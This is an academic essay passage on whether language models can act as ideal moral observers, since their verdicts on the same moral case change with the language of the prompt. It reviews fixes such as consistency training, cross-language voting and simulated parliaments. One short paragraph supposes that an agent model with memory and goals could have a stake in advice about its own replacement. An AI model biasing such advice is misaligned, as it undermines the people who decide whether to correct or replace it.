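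A relativist can go further and accept different verdicts on exactly the same facts. A version of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser that took its criteria from the user's community could condemn the parents' ultimatum by one community's standards and accept it by another's without inconsistency. But this justifies a language model's varying verdicts only if differences between communities explain the variation. A woman in Delhi who speaks both Hindi and English belongs to the same communities whichever language she types in. If she describes her quarrel once in each language, a relativised observer should give her the same verdict both times.

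The relativist also has to say which community's standards count. If a reader in Shanghai asks about a family in Ohio, the standards could come from either place, and the language of the question is at best a clue to where the reader is from. There is little evidence that models' verdicts follow the moral views of the people who speak each language. A relativised observer's verdicts could justifiably vary, but they should vary more systematically than these models' verdicts do.

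### Inconsistent if one, without authority if many

In the argument so far, the model counts as a single judge, which a defender could deny. On some views of what a judge is, the English and Chinese conversations involve two judges, each of whom may be perfectly consistent, but this defense leads to a dilemma.

If the model is a single judge, it has both condemned and supported the same ultimatum. It would still be inconsistent if it kept the same priorities and was only more lenient in Chinese. A magistrate who weighs evidence the same way every day but convicts more readily on Mondays is inconsistent too, and is unfair to the defendants who appear on Mondays.

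If there are many judges and two of them disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of the two is not an ideal observer, because Firth's definition refers to how any ideal observer would react. The user then needs a way to tell which, and the obvious methods are not convincing.

Models have often understood English best, which is a good reason to prefer the English verdict when the model has misread the Hindi story. But once the model understands both versions equally well, the amount of English text on the internet has no bearing on whether the parents were wrong. There is also some reason to prefer the default assistant's verdict, since its developers chose its character and tested it. However, the default assistant may be the one answering in both languages, and a company's choice of persona is not evidence of moral insight. Asking the model which verdict to prefer doesn't resolve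 the disagreement, because the user has to ask in some language and the answer may depend on which one.

Two ideal observers who knew everything and had no stake in the outcome might still disagree about the paternity test, as well-informed people often do. Both of the model's verdicts would then be false on Firth's definition. The ultimatum would not be wrong, because not every ideal observer would disapprove of it, and it would not be right, because not every one would approve of it. The user would still have no reason to follow one verdict over the other.

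The dilemma affects only the cases on which the verdicts differ. Even the least stable model in Li and colleagues' comparison kept most of its verdicts. However, the judges share one set of weights and may all repeat the same mistake, so their agreement gives them less authority than it would if they were independent. Pooling their verdicts might produce a better judge than any one of them, but that would not show that the model was an ideal observer to begin with.

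### Can one standpoint hold many lives?

Philosophers who appeal to full information have long faced the problem of whether many standpoints can be combined into a single, better-informed one. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati and David Sobel separately criticised theories on which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed about the lives open to her. They doubted that a single person could have that information in the way the theories require. To know what a life is like, one has to appreciate it roughly as the person living it does, and her appreciation of it can depend on her temperament, attachments and even what she doesn't know.

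A nun who has never doubted her faith and a woman who left the convent after losing hers each know something from experience that the other can't, and nobody can have unbroken faith and also remember losing it. Living one life after the other wouldn't obviously help, because someone who remembered the first life would not experience the second as a person who had known nothing else, and someone who forgot the first could not compare the two.

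Rosati and Sobel were writing about what is good for a person, but the same difficulty applies to Firth's requirement of omnipercipience. In the paternity case, the observer would have to imagine both the humiliation of a woman whose word is not enough and the fear of parents who suspect that someone is using their son. Imagining either feeling tends to make it harder to imagine the other.

This may ask too much of a judge. Courts settle disputes between landlords and tenants using testimony, and we don't require a judge to have been both. If an observer needs to know only that the demand humiliated the woman, and how badly, a good description is enough. A language model could meet only this weaker requirement, because descriptions are all it has. Assigning personas doesn't remove the difficulty of comparison. A model can speak as the woman in one conversation and as the young man's father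 in another, but it can't compare the two accounts unless someone copies both into one prompt.

### A view from everywhere

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) makes the best case for seeing a model's many standpoints as a strength. Neuman begins with John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or religion. Since nobody would know which principles favoured them, the choice should be fair. Neuman points out that real people can't forget who they are. A rich person who tries to reason this way still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Trying to forget can also do harm, since someone who sets race aside may also ignore what they know about racism.

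Rawls seeks impartiality by having people set aside their identities. A language model has no wealth, citizenship or childhood to set aside, and it loses nothing when taxes rise, but its training text includes arguments and personal testimony from people in a great many positions. Neuman suggests that a model might reach impartiality by accumulating identities instead of removing them. He calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

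The idea is strongest if a model can have knowledge of a position without a stake in it. In human beings the two usually come together. Landlords, for example, know landlords' troubles because they have them. A model with the knowledge but no stake could judge a dispute knowing everything each side would want a judge to know, and favour neither. It would also offer a reply to Rosati and Sobel, since the model would not need to live any of the lives.

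Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges its weaknesses. Training text is not a fair sample of humanity. Affluent and well-connected people produce more of it, English has a privileged place in it, and members of marginalised groups often appear only in outsiders' descriptions. A model could also produce much the same impartial-sounding prose by reasoning in the way Rawls hoped, averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the norms of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the even-handed language that post-training rewards.

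Neuman therefore proposes tests of a model's choices. In one, a researcher would ask a model with no assigned identity a policy question, then ask again after assigning it various identities, and again after telling it that it doesn't know which position it will occupy. Another test uses fictional groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a stated income, level of health and exposure to risk. If the model's decisions changed when familiar labels such as "Black" or "Christian" replaced the invented names, it would be responding to the labels as well as to the facts.

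Neuman announces data in the abstract comparing the judgments of humans, base models and fine-tuned models, but the draft reports no results and only describes tests that someone could run. The view from everywhere is so far an interesting conjecture with no findings of its own to support it.

Findings about language bear on whether a model has an integrated moral view, and they are not encouraging. A model may contain many standpoints without integrating them, just as a library can contain arguments for and against the paternity test. An integrated view would take account of every standpoint, whichever one the prompt suggested. If a model answered English and Chinese prompts from the same integrated view, it should reach the same verdict on the same facts. When it doesn't, one explanation is that each prompt draws on a different part of what the model has learned. Gilg and colleagues failed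 to find preferences common to all of a model's personas, which also suggests a lack of integration, though only for choices between tasks. Neuman's tests vary the identity in the prompt, and repeating them in several languages would be easy and useful.

Integration would be hard to define even for a model that never wavered. Neuman mentions a result by the economist John Harsanyi that shows why. Suppose that a policy leaves 90 people with a welfare of 10 and 10 people with a welfare of 2, while another leaves all 100 people with 8. Someone who has an equal chance of becoming any of them, and who maximises expected welfare, compares the averages:

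$$\frac{90\times 10+10\times 2}{100}=9.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{100\times 8}{100}=8$$

That person chooses the unequal policy. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls did, chooses the equal one, because 8 is better than 2. Both know all the facts and favour no one in particular. They disagree about how to combine the standpoints, and adding more standpoints wouldn't settle that. Neuman accepts that there is no neutral way to weight the voices in a model, and he calls any reweighting an act of political philosophy.

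Models may not always lack a stake, either. Neuman warns that a model working as an agent for a company, with a memory and long-term goals, could become an interested party. Its advice on whether the company should replace it, for example, would deserve the same caution as an employee's advice on their own replacement.

### Failing as an observer, serving as an adviser

No human being is an ideal observer, and people still give each other good moral advice. Finding that a model falls short of Firth's conditions therefore says little about whether anyone should consult it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, offer a more realistic standard. They argue that on most complicated moral questions reasonable people can disagree, so there is usually no correct answer against which to mark a model. They would ask instead whether it behaves like a reasonable agent, which requires it to:

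- reach verdicts within an acceptable range;
- justify them with adequate reasons;
- be consistent across morally similar situations;
- make only reasonable mistakes.

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one evaluated verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Only 13 tested whether a user could steer the model towards a different moral outlook, and only three tested whether the model could detect that it needed more information. Ten assessed whether verdicts fell within acceptable bounds, although Snoswell and colleagues later describe this topic as untouched.

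They also object that nearly all of these tests present cases in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant details, which they consider 99% of the work. The paternity story is less tidy than a trolley problem, but its author still chose what to include. A good adviser might ask whether the couple had discussed a test before the parents demanded one. Asking where a story took place, when the answer mattered, would also reduce a model's need to guess the setting from the language.

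Under this standard, both of the model's verdicts on the parents could be acceptable, since sensible people could take either side. The variation makes the model less consistent, but it doesn't show that either verdict is unreasonable. It also differs from the steerability that Snoswell and colleagues want in an adviser, where a user asks for a particular perspective, such as a Catholic one. A user who switches to Chinese probably means to change only the language.

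The variation does more damage to the model's justifications. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a justification is valuable only if the agent would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases. None of the papers they surveyed tested whether a model's stated reasons were the actual grounds for its verdict. Suppose a model's English answer is that the parents were wrong because their demand insulted the woman, but its Chinese answer excuses them although the insult is the same. The English reason may still be a good one, but the user can't predict from it how the model will decide the next case.

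Users can still benefit from such reasons if they do the judging themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu expect their adviser to give some advice that strikes the user as wrong, and they count this as an advantage because it makes people re-examine either their principles or their reactions. Two conflicting verdicts could have the same effect. Someone who read both might notice the insult to the woman in one answer and the parents' worry about their son in the other. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar view, that these systems should help people reflect, not act as moral authorities. However, most users ask once, in one language, and never see the other answer.

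Variation is harder to justify in a model that makes decisions than in one that gives advice. A charity might use a model to rank applications to a hardship fund, some written in English and some in Hindi. Each ranking might be defensible on its own, but an applicant who would have received the money if she had written in the other language has been treated unfairly, even if reasonable people disagree about who deserved it.

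## Should the differences be removed, kept or combined?

If a charity ranks applications with a language model and an applicant loses money because she wrote in Hindi, the charity has to do something about it. It could ask the developer to make the model's verdicts uniform across languages, or it could collect verdicts in several languages and combine them. Someone who wants advice about a family quarrel may prefer a model that judges as the people around them would, so some of the variation may be worth keeping.

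All of these plans assume that the verdicts really differ. Correcting a model or counting its votes would be pointless if only its use of "yes" and "no" had changed. Asked "Is it not wrong to read her diary?", an English speaker who sees no harm in it would say no. In some languages the natural reply is yes, meaning that it is indeed not wrong, so software that reads only the first word would wrongly record a different verdict. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, on up to 105 short moral stories. They scored each reply twice, once by its opening yes or no and once by the whole sentence. For negatively worded questions, the two sets of scores had a median correlation of only 0.67.

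### Making the verdicts uniform

A developer can train a model for consistency by showing it the same case in two languages and rewarding it when its verdicts agree. *MET* (Ayoung Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods from maths and programming. Some make the model's internal representations of other languages more like those of English, and others reward reasoning that resembles its English reasoning. The paper criticises such methods for treating reasoning in other languages as a translation of English reasoning, although different cultures apply different moral frameworks.

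Recalibration is a smaller change for models that keep their priorities but judge more leniently in one language. A developer with access to the scores behind each verdict could add a constant to the score for "wrong" whenever the model reasons in Chinese, increasing the constant until the share of harsh verdicts matched the English share. For Ernie on the Reddit stories, the constant would probably be about 1.16, based on the gap between the two intercepts.

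Adjusting the model so that the shares match across languages would not make the individual verdicts match. Some of the verdicts Li and colleagues compared became harsher when the reasoning switched to Chinese, and making the model harsher in Chinese would not remove any of those differences. The adjustment also works only when the model chooses between fixed answers, because a four-paragraph reply to a request for advice has no single score to adjust.

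The developer also has to decide how severe the verdicts should be. The models that Li and colleagues tested gave harsh verdicts on an average of 39.6% of the Reddit stories, compared with 53.6% for the forum's users. On the Chinese dilemmas, the models averaged 29.7% and the human benchmark was 50%. For most models, making the Chinese verdicts as severe as the English ones would therefore match them to a standard that is already lenient. Matching both to the forum would let a self-selected group of Reddit users set the standard.

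Copying the verdicts from a privileged language can also replace right verdicts with wrong ones. Suppose we knew the right answers to a set of cases, a model was right on 75% of them in English and 65% in Hindi, and the two sets of verdicts disagreed on 20%. Training the model to give its English verdicts in Hindi would correct the Hindi verdict in 15% of the cases and make it wrong in 5%. That would be a net improvement, but the developer would need to know which language does better to choose the right one to copy.

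The case for using the English verdict is strongest where the model understands English best, but even then English isn't always the most accurate. On one set of cases in *One Model, Many Morals*, Qwen3.5 27B matched the annotators better in Hindi (0.93), Spanish (0.92) and Russian (0.90) than in English (0.87). Having another model choose between the answers may reintroduce the preference for English. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025), models acting as judges tended to favor answers in languages with plenty of training text, even when those answers were wrong. Making every persona copy the default assistant would also risk spreading the assistant's mistakes.

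Making the model's verdicts uniform across languages would justify more trust only if it also made them right more often. Showing this would require cases on which informed speakers of every language agree, including many that the model used to get wrong in English, because copying the English verdict in those cases would spread the error to other languages.

### Keeping the differences

Lee and colleagues want a model to reason in the user's language, with moral ideas that suit the user's culture. To test this, they adapted CLASH, an English collection of 345 high-stakes situations, into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A language model drafted the adaptations and native speakers revised them. For example, a Korean story may feature the company Naver instead of Amazon. The new benchmark, MCLASH, has 1,852 situations, each with five descriptions of a character.

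The model has to work out what the character would think. In one English-language situation, a fire chief in Oregon let his crew take home wood from trees they had cut down, and a state commission reprimanded him. The character cares about ethical conduct in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes. The model should answer "ambiguous" when asked whether punishing the chief is acceptable from that character's point of view.

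MET is a two-step prompting method. The model first reads a list of 37 "grounds", such as deontology or the interests of everyone affected, and selects the relevant ones. It then reasons with them and answers yes, no or ambiguous. Both steps are in the language of the case. A trained version, MET-D, adds fine-tuning on artificial cases whose right answers follow from the characters' stated priorities. The researchers train the model only on its reasoning that led to a right answer.

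MET-D raised the scores of three small models on MCLASH by an average of 3.71 points out of 100, to about 64. The largest gain was 12.94 points, for Qwen3 8B in Malay. But the grounds contributed less than the training. Without training, the two-step prompt made almost no difference to Qwen3 4B (58.75 against 58.81) and lowered Gemma 3 4B's score by almost four points. Training Qwen3 4B without grounds in the prompt produced about two-thirds of its gain, raising its score to 61.37. Adding the grounds raised it to 62.80.

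The grounds that helped most differed between languages. In English, the model gained 9.6 points from weighing moral theories by their probability and 9.0 from reasoning from first principles. In Spanish, it gained 11.8 points from a ground that bases moral authority on relationships. In both Korean and Chinese, contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between people, raised the model's scores, while grounds for handling moral uncertainty lowered them. Lee and colleagues connect these results with Anglo-American rationalism, the Latin emphasis on family and Confucian obligations.

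These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to come up with after seeing the results. With 37 grounds and six languages, there are 222 differences, and some will be large by chance. Philosophers usually trace contractarianism to Europeans such as Hobbes, so a large gain in English would have seemed just as natural. The researchers' test of single-language training also counts against a cultural explanation. Chinese and Korean share a Confucian tradition, but training on Chinese raised the Korean score by 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Korean and Hindi share a word order but not a Confucian tradition, and training on either one raised the other's score by 2.1 points.

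A more basic problem is that MCLASH takes its right answers from a fictional character's priorities, not from what Koreans or Malays think, so a higher score means the model is better at following a described outlook. The situations also differ between languages, so the benchmark can't show whether a model's verdict on the same facts has moved closer to anyone's. MET-D may even add unwanted variation, because it makes Qwen3 4B reason in the user's language far more often, and reasoning in Chinese made the models in Li and colleagues' experiment more lenient overall.

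Developers can also preserve disagreements within a language. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) trained a model on 366 Indonesian questions from a value-alignment competition, each with answers from five people. Training on only the majority answer gave an accuracy of 0.651 on Indonesian questions, while training on all five answers gave 0.689. Rotating the order of the options, a change with no moral content, raised accuracy further to 0.715.

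A culturally adapted verdict would deserve more trust as a guide to local opinion if native speakers who judged the same facts agreed with it more often, particularly on questions where they disagree with speakers of other languages. Someone who wants to know whether local opinion is right would need a further reason to follow the verdict.

### Putting the verdicts to a vote

A developer could combine one model's verdicts in six languages by majority vote. The argument for voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the right answer, and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with five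 voters and 95% of the time with 15.

Six language versions of one model are not independent, because they share their weights. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of right votes varies when *n* judges are each right with probability *p* and their correctness has an average correlation of *r*:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

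For independent judges, *r* is zero and the variance is just $p(1-p)/n$. We can therefore ask how many independent judges would give the same variance as *n* correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the six language versions are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6), or 1.5, independent judges. Adding languages hardly helps, since the 107 in MultiTP would be equivalent to 1.66 judges, and no number of languages could exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67.

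A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Two versions that were each right 70% of the time and erred independently would disagree on 42% of cases. If they disagree on only 17%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.6, and the steadiest models in Li and colleagues' comparison changed about that share of their verdicts between English and Chinese. (The 70% is an assumption, because nobody knows how often these verdicts are right.)

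Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Together they were right on 72.0% of the questions, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel.

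Repeating the question in one language and taking a vote has a different limitation. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that repeated samples from one model on the same question are independent. But they all come from the same probabilities, so a large vote shows only which verdict the model gives most often. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, voting over five runs removed some of the noise but left much of the effect of language. It raised agreement within a language by 0.07 to 0.08 but agreement across languages by only about 0.05.

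### Are the judges better than chance?

Condorcet's other assumption, that each judge is right more often than not, matters even more. If 15 independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. We can't detect this from the votes because, as Sasahara and colleagues note, a panel whose members are 80% accurate splits in the same pattern as one whose members are 20% accurate.

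In ethics it is hard even to say what this assumption requires. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths will deny that a verdict on the paternity test can be accurate at all, and a relativist will ask by whose standard it is accurate. Someone who believes in moral truth still needs a way to check the verdicts against it. Researchers usually compare them with human judgments, which measures only agreement with people. Whole societies have been wrong about slavery, and a model trained on their writings might have agreed with them nearly every time.

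We can be fairly confident that models beat chance on plain cases of cruelty, but their verdicts probably agree on those cases anyway. A vote makes more sense on the factual questions inside a moral case, such as how reliable a paternity test is. Sasahara and colleagues restrict their analysis to questions with a ground truth, and exclude questions such as whether a policy is fair.

Most experiments that combine one model's answers across languages use questions with an answer key. *x1* (2026) put each maths problem to a model in ten languages, and the most common answer was right substantially more often than the model's original answer. On science questions, *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* found that voting across well-chosen languages beat voting over English answers, but voting across randomly chosen languages did worse than repeating or rewording the question.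 *When Languages Disagree* (2026) shows that adding languages makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, which helps only if someone can tell which one it is. No known experiment has put moral verdicts in several languages to a vote.

Combining different models' answers has matched people's judgments slightly better than using the best single models, but combining personas has not. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and measured the gap between the share of users who found an act acceptable and the share of model answers that did. The gap was about 25 percentage points for the best single models, 22 for a panel of different models, and 29 for a model given personas that matched the users' ages and genders.

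Sampling moral values did help. Russo and colleagues identified 60 values in the users' explanations and estimated how often people appealed to each one on a given topic. For each answer, they then drew a random set of these values and told the model to judge by it. The gap fell to 8 points overall, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most. They estimated the values from the same collection of dilemmas they used for the test, so a test on new ones would be more convincing. The standard is also resemblance to a Reddit forum, so a model could meet it perfectly by reproducing the forum's mistakes in the same proportions.

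A vote across a model's answers in different languages would deserve more trust than one answer if it were more accurate than both the model's answer in its best single language and a vote across an equal number of rewordings in that language. Measuring accuracy would require right answers from a source other than the models, and it is unclear what that source would be for a contested moral case.

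### Parliaments and debates

Voting counts verdicts without letting the standpoints answer each other. In a moral parliament, an idea that Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, take from the philosopher Toby Ord, each ethical theory has delegates who debate and then vote. In the automated version, a deontologist, a utilitarian and a virtue ethicist each draft an answer, revise one another's drafts and score the results from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest weighted total wins:

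$$S(A)=w_1s_1(A)+w_2s_2(A)+w_3s_3(A)$$

The weights *w* express the designer's confidence in each theory, and small changes in them can decide the result. Suppose that the three delegates score answer A at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, and answer B at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, A wins by 0.57 to 0.53. If the weight of the second delegate, the utilitarian, rises to 0.4 and the other two fall to 0.3 each, B wins by 0.56 to 0.54. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring stage, where the parliament's error was 57.3% lower than a single prompt's. The parliament's prompts contained worked examples and the single prompt did not, so the examples may explain the improvement.

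In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to run complete debates in which six personas had to choose one of four policies for sharing 32 ventilators among 58 patients. In a second debate, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist. Both panels chose the same policy, but the four personas in both debates changed their final positions. Zohny attributes these changes to the new members. However, he ran each panel only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the positions might also have changed if the original six had debated again.

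Debate can also push verdicts in a direction that nobody chose. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that copies of a model were more willing to approve of breaking moral rules after discussing a dilemma together than the model was alone. *MAEBE* (2025) reports that models in a group tended to move towards the ends of the rating scale. Debate between cultural personas may instead hide their disagreement. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) told the personas to turn culture-specific details into general principles, but those details may be what the personas disagreed about.

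The best results come from debates about what a culture's norms are. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) found that debate between two models improved accuracy in 20 of 21 settings on a benchmark of social norms. The benchmark's questions are factual and have known answers, so this result doesn't show that debate improves moral judgment.

Pooling can overturn a unanimous view. According to *Accounting for Context* (2026), many ways of combining moral evaluations violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if everyone prefers one option, the group does too. In an invented example, policy A gets 90% approval in English and 40% in Hindi, while policy B gets 80% and 30%, so A leads in both languages. If 80% of A's ratings are in Hindi and 80% of B's are in English, the pooled approval is 50% for A and 70% for B. Collecting equal numbers of ratings in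 each language would prevent this particular reversal.

A simulated parliament would need to reach the same decision when the same members debated again, and when they debated in another language, before anyone could trust it over a single answer. Its designers would also have to defend their choice of delegates and weights, since these can determine the outcome.

### Showing users how the verdict varies

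Someone thinking about the parents' ultimatum may not need a combined verdict. A chatbot could report that it blamed the parents in English but not in Chinese, that rewording the English story also changed its verdict, and that its answers differed on how much the insult to the woman mattered. This would address Li and colleagues' worry that users get different verdicts in different languages without knowing it.

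However, users can easily misread disagreement, because advisers will often split even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that six independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a factual question. Sasahara and colleagues' formula gives a 57% chance that at least two will be on each side. A close vote still makes the majority less reliable. With 14 such advisers, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

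Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing several displays: the separate verdicts, the verdicts with the margin and an estimate of confidence, and a single reconciled answer with the full vote available. Whichever a service uses, they would keep a minority answer visible if it warns of a serious risk. In the paternity case, that might be the one reply that mentions the pressure could cause the woman to relapse. A bare tally is probably the worst choice for moral questions, because "five languages to one" suggests six independent judgments, when the six verdicts together may be worth only one and a half.

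Sasahara and colleagues ran no experiment with users, so it is unknown whether any of these displays would help. To justify the extra reading, a display would need to lead users to rely less on unsteady verdicts without losing confidence in steady ones. It should also help them notice considerations they would otherwise have missed. A fair test would compare it with a single answer that sets out both sides, which might help as much with a sixth of the reading.

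The charity has to decide who gets the money, so it can't pass the disagreement on to its applicants. But it could run each application through the model in both English and Hindi, and have a person review those whose ranking changes.
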